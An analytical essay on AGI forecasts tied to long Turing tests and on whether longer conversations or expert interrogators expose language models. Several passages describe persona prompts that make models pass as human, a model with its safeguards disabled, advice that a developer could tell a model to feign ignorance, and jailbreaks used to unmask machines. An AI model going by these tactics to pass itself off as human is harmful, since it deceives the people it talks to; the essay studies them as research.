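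In January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety put the chance of AGI, on average, at 31 per cent by 2030, 63 per cent by 2050 and 81 per cent by 2100. Individual estimates for 2030 ranged from 20 to 40 per cent, and members' estimates of the year by which AGI was as likely as not ranged from 2034 to 2060. Samotsvety cautioned that its track record came mostly from questions that resolved within 12 months, so its past accuracy is limited evidence for forecasts that reach to 2100.

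Manifold's *AGI When?* market also treats passing a Turing test as the mark of AGI, and it supplies the date for a clock on the site's AI page. The market resolves to the year in which a system exists that could pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, and it gives both Barnett's question and the bet as models for the test. Because the system only has to be capable of passing, the market could in principle resolve without a test, but someone would then have to judge whether the system would have passed.

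The expected year shown on the Manifold market is a poor guide to what its traders believe. It was 2031 in April 2025, 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 by May 2026. The site calculates it as a mean, weighting each year by its probability, and traders treat 2049 as "2049 or later". When the mean was 2031, one trader calculated that 62 per cent of the probability lay in the years up to 2029, so the median was no later than 2029.

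The value of 2046 also conflicts with the 54 per cent chance that traders on the same site gave the bet a month later. If 54 per cent of the probability lies in 2029 or earlier, the mean cannot be later than about 2038, even if all the rest lies in 2049. The total amount traded barely changed between March and May, so a few trades probably moved the headline figure by ten years.

### When the test and its consequences come apart

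When Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) posted *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter writing as aogara objected to Samotsvety's definition. The commenter called the adversarial test an odd thing to forecast, because a machine might pass it before or after AI has the consequences people care about. Interrogators might still be able to identify an AI long after AI had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. A machine might also pass but have little economic effect, because regulation held it back or because it cost more than human labour. It might also pose no serious danger, for example if it did not pursue goals of its own.

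Samotsvety acknowledged in its post that people might still be able to identify an AGI as a machine long after "its economic value and capabilities are very high".

Other forecasts suggest that forecasters do not assume a system that passes the test would transform society. After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed participants about AGI, defined this time as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or cause a comparably profound transformation. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave this a 13 per cent chance by 2070, and experts 25 per cent. In the tournament, however, the superforecasters' median date for a system that met the four test conditions was 2060, so they thought such a system more likely than not by 2070.

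The two groups of respondents were not identical, the survey offered no reward for accuracy, and people may answer differently when asked for a date instead of a probability. These differences could account for some of the gap, but the gap is wide. The survey also ran from November 2022 to February 2023, mostly after ChatGPT's release, which should have raised the estimates if it had any effect.

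In October 2025 Metaculus listed a question on whether, before 2030, an AI would successfully follow an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The community forecast was 13 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the bet over the same period. Only 65 people had answered, and legal or commercial concerns could prevent anyone from trying the task. Still, most forecasters on the site evidently did not expect an AI that succeeded in a long conversation to succeed in business too.

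Aogara proposed forecasting AI's consequences directly, such as economic growth, AI's share of the inputs to the economy, the risk of human extinction or disempowerment, and the first year in which world energy use is more than 30 per cent higher than in any earlier year. Anybody can check economic figures year by year, although aogara accepted that they would probably lag behind the most advanced systems. Nuño Sempere, who co-wrote the post, replied that gross domestic product (GDP) misses much of the value people create. Wikipedia, for instance, is worth far more than it adds to GDP.

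Misha Yagudin, a co-author, answered the main objection by pointing out that Samotsvety had told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit" to avoid awkward cases. Aogara called this fair enough but doubted that the definition rested on one agreed concept, since different kinds of AI progress carry different risks. That doubt seems justified, because if each forecaster decides privately what the spirit of the definition is, two people who both answer 31 per cent may have different events in mind. No one could score their answers later without first settling what they meant.

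Forecasters accept imperfect events such as a Turing test because they need something they can score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that nobody can check a forecaster's calibration on AGI directly, so researchers have to track accuracy on intermediate questions that resolve. It cites a 2011–2015 tournament sponsored by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, where such tracking identified people and methods that did much better than the baseline. The paper also notes that changing a question's wording can move the median forecast date by decades, which is a strong reason to settle on a definite event, even a flawed one, before asking when it will happen.

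The long test meets this need only in part, because it can give forecasters a definite target but not much practice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters learn soon whether they were right. In October 2025, the median forecast for the long test was about three and a half years away, and the question will resolve only once.

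## Does a longer conversation expose a machine?

Barnett's definition and the bet both set the test at two hours, on the assumption that a machine is less able to sustain a long imitation than a short one. This is sound in theory if the machine's replies differ from a person's in ways an interrogator can notice, but experiments have given it little support so far. Extending the test from the usual five minutes to fifteen did not expose language models that had good instructions on how to behave, and nobody appears to have published a controlled test of an hour or more with a model from 2025 or 2026.

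### How evidence adds up

A single reply rarely proves that a candidate is human or a machine, but it can make one possibility slightly more likely. A typing error, for example, is weak evidence that the candidate is human if people make more of them than machines do. The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a human would give the reply divided by the probability that a machine would. Statisticians often take the natural logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats, so that they can add the evidence from independent replies.

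Suppose each reply gives, on average, 0.02 nats of evidence for the right answer, which multiplies the odds of that answer by only 1.02. The evidence varies from reply to reply by far more than this, and nearly half of the replies favour the wrong answer, so an interrogator who had to decide after one reply would be right 54 per cent of the time.

With more replies, the misleading ones increasingly cancel out. The average total grows in proportion to the number of replies, n, while the typical random error grows only with the square root of n. An ideal interrogator, who knows how often people and machines give each kind of reply and weighs them all correctly, is right with probability

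Φ(√(n × 0.02 / 2))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The formula holds if the evidence from each reply follows a bell curve, the replies are independent, and human and machine are equally likely at the start. In a three-party test, n is the total number of replies from both candidates.

The table below uses the rate of replies from a 15-minute experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Interrogators saw about 22 replies in all, assuming the candidates sent half the messages. The amounts of evidence per reply are invented.

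| Replies | Length of test | Accuracy at 0.02 nats a reply | Accuracy at 0.005 nats | Accuracy at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | About five minutes | 61% | 56% | 50% |
| 22 | 15 minutes | 68% | 59% | 50% |
| 88 | One hour | 83% | 68% | 50% |
| 176 | Two hours | 91% | 75% | 50% |

At 0.02 nats of evidence per reply, the ideal interrogator does only a little better than guessing in a five-minute game but is right nine times out of ten after two hours. Reaching 99 per cent accuracy would take about 540 replies, or a little over six hours. With a quarter of the evidence per reply, the interrogator needs four times as many replies to do as well.

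If people and machines produce every possible conversation equally often, a conversation provides no evidence about which one the judge is talking to, whether it lasts two minutes or two days. This condition has to hold for whole conversations, because a machine might write single messages exactly as people do and still contradict itself over an hour. Its later replies would then provide more evidence than its early ones.

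Later replies can also add less evidence than earlier ones, because replies from the same candidate are not fully independent. Suppose machines are on average more formal than people, but individuals in both groups vary. A long conversation shows precisely how formal this candidate is, but some people are as formal as the average machine. If the standard deviation within each group equals the gap between the two averages, an interrogator who judges one candidate by formality can never be right more than 69 per cent of the time. If accuracy is again 54 per cent after one reply, it would reach 63 per cent after 22 replies and only 68 per cent after 176. To do better than 69 per cent, the interrogator needs a different kind of evidence.

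### Why people fall short of the ideal

Human interrogators forget much of what they read. *X-TURING* (Wu, Wu and Zhao, 2024) cites psychological research suggesting that people remember the first and last parts of a sequence best. An interrogator who does not scroll back could easily miss a contradiction between the 30th minute and the 80th. People also return to the same few subjects, and a tenth question about hobbies is likely to reveal less than the first.

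Interrogators also get tired. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* lists fatigue as a possible limitation of an experiment that took about nine minutes, including the questionnaire. In a trial of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, each interrogator would conduct eight hours of interviews.

An interrogator can also misread the evidence. Someone who believes that machines never use slang will treat each slang word as evidence of a human, even when the machine has instructions to use slang. More replies then make the interrogator surer of the wrong answer. If each reply moved an interrogator towards the wrong answer by an average of 0.02 nats, accuracy would fall from 39 per cent after 8 replies to 9 per cent after 176.

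### Five minutes with and without a persona

Jones and Bergen found signs of such misreading in their five-minute games. Their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 and expands the 2025 preprint that reported a pass in the short test. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

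Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human foil. In each three-party game, the interrogator held both conversations at once on a split screen. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the interrogator had to decide after five minutes at most. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of 8 messages in 4.2 minutes. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* takes this to mean about four messages from each side of a conversation, so an interrogator would have seen about eight replies in total from the two candidates.

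The main machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games, Jones and Bergen gave the models only a basic prompt, telling them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. This prompt also included recent news and the instructions that human participants received. In other games, Jones and Bergen added a persona prompt, telling the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this prompt because it worked best of the five they had tried in a preliminary study.

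The study included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were trying, because interrogators who clicked at random would also give a machine a win rate of 50 per cent. They correctly chose the human in 77 per cent of the games with ELIZA, so they were not simply guessing.

The table gives the machines' win rates, including those from the later 15-minute study.

| Machine and prompt | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
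|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | Not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | Not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its five-minute games across the two groups and LLaMa won 56 per cent. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent and LLaMa won 38 per cent. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that had only the basic prompt, won 21 per cent, slightly less than ELIZA's 23 per cent. In a UC San Diego news release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear human but might be less able to work out how to do so.

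Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games, well above the 50 per cent that perfect imitation would produce. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each candidate with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does. But the result also means that GPT-4.5's conversations differed noticeably from the human foils', because an interrogator who reversed every choice would have been right in 73 per cent of these games.

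Getting 73 per cent right from eight replies requires about 0.09 nats per reply, more than four times the figure in the first example. The five-minute games therefore contained a fair amount of evidence that GPT-4.5 was the machine, but the interrogators took it as evidence that GPT-4.5 was the human. More time would not necessarily have corrected this mistake, since they received no feedback after each game. An interrogator would also need to know how GPT-4.5 tends to reply, because reversing every choice would have failed badly against ELIZA.

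### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen ran a third study, with 205 people from Prolific, to answer the objection that five minutes is too short. Each of the 396 games lasted the full 15 minutes because interrogators could not stop early. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the study used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt.

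The longer games did not expose either language model. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, just above chance after a statistical correction, and LLaMa won 56 per cent, not significantly different from chance. ELIZA won only 17 per cent, so the interrogators were again paying attention.

Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65 per cent in five-minute conversations to 56 per cent in fifteen-minute ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17 per cent. LLaMa's overall win rate was 56 per cent at both lengths, but the five-minute figure includes the undergraduates, who were harder to fool. If length had no effect, luck would produce a change at least as large as either of these falls about one time in ten, so neither is strong evidence by itself. The third study also took place later and with different people, who may have had more practice at recognising chatbots.

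ELIZA's result is close to what the accumulation model predicts. Prolific interrogators were right in 73 per cent of five-minute games against ELIZA. With the same evidence per reply, they would be right in 84 per cent of games with 22 replies, and the observed figure was 83 per cent. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that ordinary interrogators can use extra time when they read the evidence correctly.

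LLaMa's result fits less well. If interrogators had kept misreading its replies in the same way, its win rate should have risen from 65 to about 73 per cent. Instead, it fell to 56 per cent. So the extra conversation may have corrected some mistaken impressions without giving interrogators enough good evidence to identify the machine.

With about 150 games for each language model, the study has a margin of error of around eight percentage points, which is too large to rule out a modest benefit from length. The study does rule out the 68 per cent accuracy of the ideal interrogator in the first example, because its interrogators were right in only 41 per cent of games against GPT-5 and 44 per cent against LLaMa. At the top of the margin of error, the true accuracy against LLaMa would be about 52 per cent, and if evidence kept accumulating at the same rate, two hours would raise it to only 56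 per cent. To do better than that, a two-hour test would have to bring out weaknesses that do not show in the first quarter of an hour.

Jones and Bergen also compared longer and shorter games within each study. In the five-minute games, interrogators who took longer were slightly more accurate overall, but the link was not statistically significant. It was significant and positive for LLaMa but negative for ELIZA. In the 15-minute games, the number of messages had no detectable effect on accuracy for any machine.

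These comparisons are weaker evidence about the effect of length than they seem. Interrogators could end a five-minute game early, and one who spotted ELIZA at once would have no reason to continue. Easy games would therefore tend to be shorter than hard ones, which could hide any benefit of extra time or even make extra time look harmful. The number of messages in a 15-minute game also depends on how fast the participants type and how long their messages are.

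### A test with no time limit

*A Rigorous Turing Test* reports a very different result, with only one of 37 interrogators mistaking the machine for the person. Sharon Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand let interrogators continue until they were ready to decide. Each interrogator sat in a room with two laptops, one connected to a person in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo. The interrogator finished by labelling one laptop "HUMAN" and the other "COMPUTER".

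The researchers suggest that machines may have passed in other studies because the time limits were shorter. However, their own games against the machine lasted only about 14 minutes on average, almost the same as in Jones and Bergen's third study. Length therefore cannot explain why interrogators were right 97 per cent of the time in New Zealand but only about 42 per cent of the time in Jones and Bergen's study.

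If the evidence in the New Zealand games had accumulated at a steady rate, interrogators would have been right about 88 per cent of the time after five minutes, close to the 83 per cent accuracy of the San Diego undergraduates against GPT-4o with the basic prompt. Only four of the New Zealand games ended within five minutes, and the interrogator was right in all four.

The prompt is a more likely explanation. It cast GPT-4-Turbo as a University of Canterbury student with a gender-neutral name and left the rest of the personality up to the model. It called for replies of up to two sentences in "formal language" but with frequent grammatical errors and missing punctuation, a strange combination for a student chatting online. It also called for a wait before each answer, which a language model cannot produce by writing text. Unless the software added a delay, as Jones and Bergen's did based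 on the length of each message, fast replies could have revealed the machine.

The effect of prompts is large enough to make this plausible. With Prolific interrogators, removing LLaMa's persona lowered its five-minute win rate from 65 to 47 per cent, about twice the drop that came with the longer games. GPT-4.5's rate fell from 76 to 42 per cent when its persona was removed.

GPT-4-Turbo is also older than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but age alone is unlikely to explain the result. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports an earlier five-minute test in which interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time when it had a persona prompt. In a later round, the figure for GPT-4o was 77 per cent. Those were two-party tests, which are probably easier for the machine because the interrogator has no parallel conversation with a human for comparison. Even so, models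 of that generation could be convincing with the right instructions.

The setting may also have helped the New Zealand interrogators. They came from the same university as the foils, so they could ask about things local students would know. Jones and Bergen think this kind of shared knowledge may explain why their undergraduates did better than the people from Prolific. The New Zealand participants also attended in person, practised with the software beforehand and played one game each, while the San Diego participants played eight. Testing GPT-4-Turbo with the more successful persona prompt under the New Zealand conditions would show how much each of these differences mattered, but nobody has done this yet.

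*A Rigorous Turing Test* found that the length of a conversation had no significant effect on whether interrogators were right. Interrogators made only one mistake in the 37 games against the machine, too few to show whether length mattered there. Most of the mistakes came from a second set of 37 games, in which a man imitated a woman. The duration analysis does not support the claim in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, which cites an earlier version of this New Zealand study as evidence that longer conversations improve detection.

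The man-woman games lasted 24 minutes on average, ten minutes longer than the machine games, yet interrogators were right in only 43 per cent of them. People evidently keep asking questions when the choice is hard, and the extra time does not always help them. On the stricter reading of Turing's rules, the machine has to cause as many mistakes as the man, so its result should be compared with that 43 per cent. The results for GPT-5 and LLaMa in the 15-minute games were very close to this, though the participants and conditions were different.

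In 2025, Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría reported another negative result, in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. Each session lasted about seven minutes on WhatsApp. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test*, he did not specify whether interrogators talked to the two candidates at the same time or one after the other.

Guessing would produce nine or more correct answers out of ten only about 1 per cent of the time, so his interrogators probably could tell the difference. But ten games are too few to show how well, since the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test. Even if that conclusion is right, the result is not evidence that longer conversations expose a machine, because seven minutes is less than half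 the length at which GPT-5 and LLaMa passed.

### Other attempts to measure the effect of length

Wu and colleagues reported a much steeper decline. They had language models imitate real people, using those people's chat histories, then asked 236 volunteers to read pairs of conversations and pick out the one with the machine. GPT-4 passed as human in 51.9 per cent of judgements after three turns, 38.9 per cent after ten, and 13.3 per cent after 110. Each turn consisted of one or more messages from one side and the response.

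Only the step from three to ten turns is a fair comparison, because it gave the volunteers more to read. In the 110-turn version, the model wrote both sides of the first 100 turns, then chatted with a real person for ten more, and the volunteers judged only those ten. They had no more text than in the ten-turn version, so the fall from ten to 110 turns must come from a change in how the model wrote.

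The models became wordier as conversations went on. After three turns in conversations that alternated strictly between the two sides, messages from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were about 2 words longer than those of the person it was imitating. After 110 turns, they were about 17 words longer. If this happened in a real two-hour conversation, later replies would be stronger evidence of a machine than early ones, and a long test would be harder to pass than the 15-minute results suggest. But a person's messages might keep the model closer to a normal style than 100 turns of its own writing did. All the models also date from 2024 or earlier.

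*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* also reports much better detection in a longer test. Its experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model about 1/400 the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B. In the simple version, participants chatted with one candidate for two minutes. In the enhanced version, they compared a machine and a human for five minutes and could earn a bonus. When the model was given a persona prompt, accuracy was 44 per cent in the simple version and 71 per cent in the enhanced one.

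The two versions differ in more than length. Comparing the machine with a human would help the interrogator even if the conversations were equally long, since the interrogator sees twice as many replies. The two accuracy figures also measure different things. Every candidate in the simple version was a machine, so participants inclined to suspect a machine had an advantage that they lost in the enhanced version.

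Tests using speech have not shown a clear effect of length either. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations and grouped the results by dialogue length. It found no significant trend in accuracy, either for dialogues between two people or for those between a person and a machine. As in the text experiments, the lengths compared were not randomly assigned, so other differences between short and long dialogues could have hidden an effect.

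### The missing two-hour test

No one has yet run a test as long as the bet and Barnett's question require. In May 2026, Jones and Bergen still listed tests of an hour or several hours as future work. *A Rigorous Turing Test*, revised in August 2026, reviews no earlier test that long. The longest limit it mentions is 25 minutes, used in some years of the Loebner Prize.

A direct test would randomly assign similar interrogators to short or long games against the same model with the same prompt. If evidence accumulated at 0.02 nats a reply, accuracy would rise by seven percentage points between five and 15 minutes, and researchers would need more than 700 games of each length for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. Between five minutes and two hours, accuracy would rise by 30 points, and about 31 games of each length would be enough. The two-hour games would take interrogators 62 hours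 in total, compared with 99 hours for the 396 games in the 15-minute study.

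## Do expert and motivated interrogators do better?

Most of the interrogators in these experiments were students or online workers with no special skill and no reward for being right. Better interrogators might expose machines that fooled them. Some evidence suggests that AI experts recognise a machine's answers better than other people do, and that a more demanding test with bonuses produces more correct verdicts. But the experts judged finished answers, and the test with bonuses also differed in several other ways.

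### Three kinds of expertise

An expert interrogator could be an expert in a subject, in people, or in how language models fail. Each would look for different things.

An expert in a subject, such as a chemist or a historian, can tell whether an answer is right. That would have exposed ELIZA at once, but current models can answer many questions correctly in most subjects, so a correct answer is weak evidence either way. A subject expert would do better to check whether the candidate knows what a person with its claimed background would know. Someone claiming to be a nurse should be able to describe a shift handover and may well be vague about organic chemistry. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, describes a live test in which technical terms from physics and chemistry helped to separate the candidates, because the AI handled them easily and lay people often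 didn't. However, an interrogator who relies on such differences may mistake a well-read human for a machine, as happened to Cynthia Clay in 1991.

An expert in people, such as a psychologist or a police interviewer, would look at how a candidate remembers, hesitates or takes offence, and whether its feelings fit its story. This skill may help less than it seems to, because language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about these things.

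An expert in how language models fail would give little weight to slang and typing errors, because a model can be prompted to adopt a persona that uses both. This interrogator would try messages that models handle differently from people, such as nonsense, requests that many models refuse, and "jailbreaks", which are messages meant to make a model drop its instructions. Joseph Weintraub drew on this kind of knowledge when he suggested typing gibberish at his own Loebner program.

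These experts could easily disagree. A moving reply about a grandmother's funeral might persuade the psychologist that the candidate is human, while the AI expert would see it as the kind of reply models write well.

### What ordinary interrogators ask

Jones and Bergen sorted the five-minute games in their study by the strategies interrogators used, and a game could fall into more than one category. The most common strategy was small talk about daily activities or personal details, which appeared in 61 per cent of games. Interrogators asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half of the games, and simply asked whether the candidate was human in 19 per cent. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

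Interrogators were right most often in games where they typed something strange, such as random keystrokes, or tried a jailbreak. Both strategies were rare. Interrogators were right least often in games where they asked about the weather or human experience.

The interrogators chose their own questions, so those who sent strange messages may have been better at the game anyway, as Jones and Bergen acknowledge. The results therefore don't show that interrogators would do better if they typed nonsense and stopped asking about love. Suppose that a fifth of interrogators are skilled and are right 70 per cent of the time, while the rest are right 45 per cent of the time, whatever they ask. If the skilled ones send strange messages in 20 per cent of their games and the others in 5 per cent, accuracy will be about 58 per cent in games with a strange message and 49 per cent in games without one,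 even though the messages have no effect.

An interrogator may also try a jailbreak to confirm an existing suspicion, so the jailbreak may not be what exposed the machine. The comparison appears to combine games against all the machines, including ELIZA, which often gave odd replies and usually lost. If odd replies prompted odd messages, those messages would be more common in easy games.

One of Jones and Bergen's comparisons suggests that the interrogator matters a lot. The undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific workers, who were more likely to ask about emotions or invite the candidate to say something taboo. But the undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the strategies. To find out which questions work, researchers would have to assign them to interrogators at random.

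Interrogators' reasons for their verdicts show a similar mismatch. They most often cited linguistic style (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), but they were most accurate when they cited how a candidate handled questions, or its ignorance. One interrogator judged a candidate to be human because it did not know something "that any AI should know". Knowing what machines are likely to know helps an interrogator, but a developer can also use that knowledge by telling a model to plead ignorance.

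### Does knowing about AI help?

Participants in Jones and Bergen's studies rated their own knowledge of language models and reported how often they used chatbots. Neither answer consistently predicted accuracy in the five-minute studies, and neither predicted it in the 15-minute one.

This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because people rate their own knowledge inaccurately and by different standards, so someone who has read a few articles may choose the same number as an engineer. Psychology students and online workers also probably include few people who study language models for a living, so a real advantage among those specialists would hardly change the average. Daily chatbot use is poor practice for this task too, because the chatbot openly behaves as an assistant, while an interrogator has to recognise one posing as a bored 19-year-old.

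Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can reliably tell people from machines. Zhang and colleagues did part of this when they gave 33 AI experts the same language tasks as their other judges, which involved labelling image captions, word associations and speakers in conversations as human or machine. The experts recognised AI answers more accurately than non-experts, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their accuracy on human answers.

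The second result suggests that the experts probably had some real skill and were not just more likely to answer "machine". With only 33 experts, however, a small loss of accuracy on human answers could have gone unnoticed. The experts also judged existing answers from people or machines and could not ask questions themselves.

Schooling in general did not help. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in the language tasks between judges with different levels of education.

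### What bonuses and better conditions add

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* reports the most direct attempt to show that interrogators do better under better conditions. Avraham Rahimov, Orel Zamler and Amos Azaria of Ariel University in Israel recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers in the two-minute simple test talked to one machine and earned a fixed 50 cents.

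In the five-minute enhanced test, which added a human foil, each participant received instructions for only one role, then took a short quiz that screened out inattentive people. If the interrogator identified both candidates correctly, the interrogator and the foil each received a 50-cent bonus, which doubled their pay.

The table shows how often participants were right. The machine was the same small Llama model throughout, with or without a persona prompt.

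| Machine's instructions | Simple test | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 68% (28 of 41) | 93% (27 of 29) |
| Persona | 44% (18 of 41) | 71% (22 of 31) |

Chance alone would produce differences this large only about one or two times in a hundred. The paper's test statistics do not match its counts, but both differences remain significant when the statistics are recalculated.

The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from motivation, because the length and format of the test changed too. The quiz could have raised accuracy by removing careless people, without making anybody a better interrogator. The bonus also gave the foils a reason to be convincing, so even if the bonus alone raised accuracy, the foils might have been responsible. Separating these causes would require changing one thing at a time, for example by running the enhanced test with and without the bonus.

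The enhanced test raised accuracy by 25 to 27 points, while the persona prompt lowered it by 24 points in the simple test and 22 in the enhanced one. A short list of instructions to the machine therefore roughly cancelled the benefit of what the researchers had done to help the interrogators. Even with a bonus at stake, nearly three in ten interrogators picked one of the smallest language models available as the human.

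Accuracy was higher in the enhanced test at every level of self-described AI experience. In the simple test with a persona, "advanced" users did worse than "intermediate" ones. The researchers suggested overconfidence as a possible reason, but with 41 people divided among three levels, the difference may equally have been due to chance.

A live test by Zhang and colleagues gives a better idea of what determined questioning can do. Each judge questioned a human and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo through a mobile app, with a limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges, and tried to tell which was which. The judges were right every time, even when the human candidates tried to pass as machines.

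But GPT-3.5-Turbo made this easy, because its replies sometimes included refusals that identified it as an AI program, and their timing and length still differed from a person's despite the researchers' adjustments. The researchers then repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3 70B, with its safeguards disabled, in 188 trials with 28 participants. The judges no longer scored perfectly in conversations of up to eight exchanges, although they did better as the number of exchanges rose. Much of the judges' earlier success may therefore have depended on safety features that a developer trying to pass the test would remove.

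### Judging a transcript and asking the questions

An interrogator should have a large advantage over someone who only reads the conversation, because the interrogator can follow up weak answers and see how long replies take. Two studies from the San Diego group tested this by giving transcripts of finished Turing tests to new judges.

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, had 109 psychology students read transcripts from an earlier online experiment. The students were right 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for the original interrogators. But those interrogators had come to the experiment through social media, so the two groups may have differed in more than their role.

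The follow-up removed this problem by drawing both groups from the same student population at the same time. Rathi, Bergen and Jones reported in *Judging the Judges* that live interrogators were right in 64 per cent of 616 two-party games. Fifty other students who read samples of the transcripts were right 60 per cent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The live interrogators were better at identifying machines (60 per cent against 53), while the readers were slightly better at identifying humans (73 per cent against 71). If half the candidates had been human, the overall gap would have been about 2.5 points.

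Ordinary interrogators therefore seem to gain little from asking their own questions. Rathi and colleagues suggest that interrogators may not know which questions would reveal the most, or that current models may hold up under questioning. Training might help considerably in the first case but might not in the second. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because the readers saw only the questions that untrained students asked.

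Most people have little skill at recognising machine-written prose, a related task. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by language models. Accuracy was about 59 per cent. People found structured and factual texts easier than complex genres, and they barely improved as they went on. Personal characteristics other than age affected their accuracy.

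A good judge of text would have some advantage in a live test, but probably less than might be expected. The participants in this study associated monotony and a lack of cohesion with machine writing, and these are easier to see in an article than in a chat message of a dozen words. A persona prompt can also remove the polish that readers have learned to notice. An interrogator has to draw out revealing answers as well as recognise them, and reading essays gives no practice in drawing them out.

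An interrogator with two hours could ask for a long piece of writing and judge it as a text. This would help a skilled reader, provided the human foils were also willing to write one. Rathi and colleagues used separate groups for reading and questioning, so their results do not show whether the best readers would also be the best interrogators. Giving the same people both tasks would be an inexpensive way to find out, and could help an organiser choose interrogators for a long test.

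### Machines as judges

Machines can leave traces in their writing that people fail to notice. Zhang and colleagues trained simple statistical classifiers to label answers as human or machine. The table compares how often human judges and the classifiers recognised a machine's answer. The classifier's figure for word associations comes from *Can You Spot the Bot?*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study.

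| Task | Human judges | Trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 46% | 83% |
| Word associations | 47% | 91% |
| Conversation | 47% | 67% |

In conversation, the classifier recognised human speakers about as often as people did (65 per cent against 66), although it was given single sentences and people saw whole exchanges. Blenderbot was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to detect and the hardest for human judges. Evidently, a conversation can feel human even when its sentences are statistically unusual.

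The study used 1,916 human judges and 72,191 tests across three language tasks and three vision tasks. It was published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026 as *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. In the 2025 manuscript, Zhang and colleagues averaged the judges' accuracy on human and machine answers, so 50 per cent meant they could not tell the two apart. The averages were 57 per cent for captions, 53 per cent for word associations and 57 per cent for conversation. For GPT-4o, a single model that did all six tasks, they ranged from 44 to 56 per cent. These tests were short and mostly passive, and a determined questioner might well be better at telling humans from machines.

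Much of the classifiers' advantage came from having more training examples than the human judges. When the researchers trained them on only as many examples as the judges had received with feedback, people did better on captions, the classifiers did better on word associations, and the two were about equal on conversation. The classifiers also did worse on machines that were not in their training data. On conversations with those machines, they scored slightly below human judges, who had the advantage of seeing the whole exchange.

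General-purpose chatbots are much worse judges than trained classifiers. In the San Diego follow-up, GPT-4o was right about only 49 per cent of the transcripts, because it called 81 per cent of all candidates human. Chatbots also judged poorly when they could question candidates live. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a Université Paris Cité study in which seven language models put up to ten questions each to a hidden person or machine. The models called almost every candidate human. They accepted real people in 123 of 140 tests, but identified a machine in only 3 of 49 tests when it had minimal instructions, and never when it had a detailed persona.

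As interrogators, ChatGPT asked mainly about emotions, memories and relationships, Claude about thinking and reasoning, and Mistral a surprising amount about hobbies. None of these approaches worked. The models dated from about spring or summer 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result suggests that a system able to imitate people may not know how to detect an imitation.

Because the Kapor–Kurzweil rules forbid machine assistance, a machine could pass their test while software could still pick it out easily.

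### Interrogators learn, and so do developers

The evidence that interrogators improve with practice is mixed. In the 2024 transcript study, accuracy rose as the students worked through their 50 transcripts, even without feedback. Many said they first checked for formality and good grammar, and later came to suspect misplaced or excessive slang. The 2025 follow-up found no improvement. Zhang and colleagues told some judges after each practice trial whether they were right, but the gains afterwards were too small to be statistically significant.

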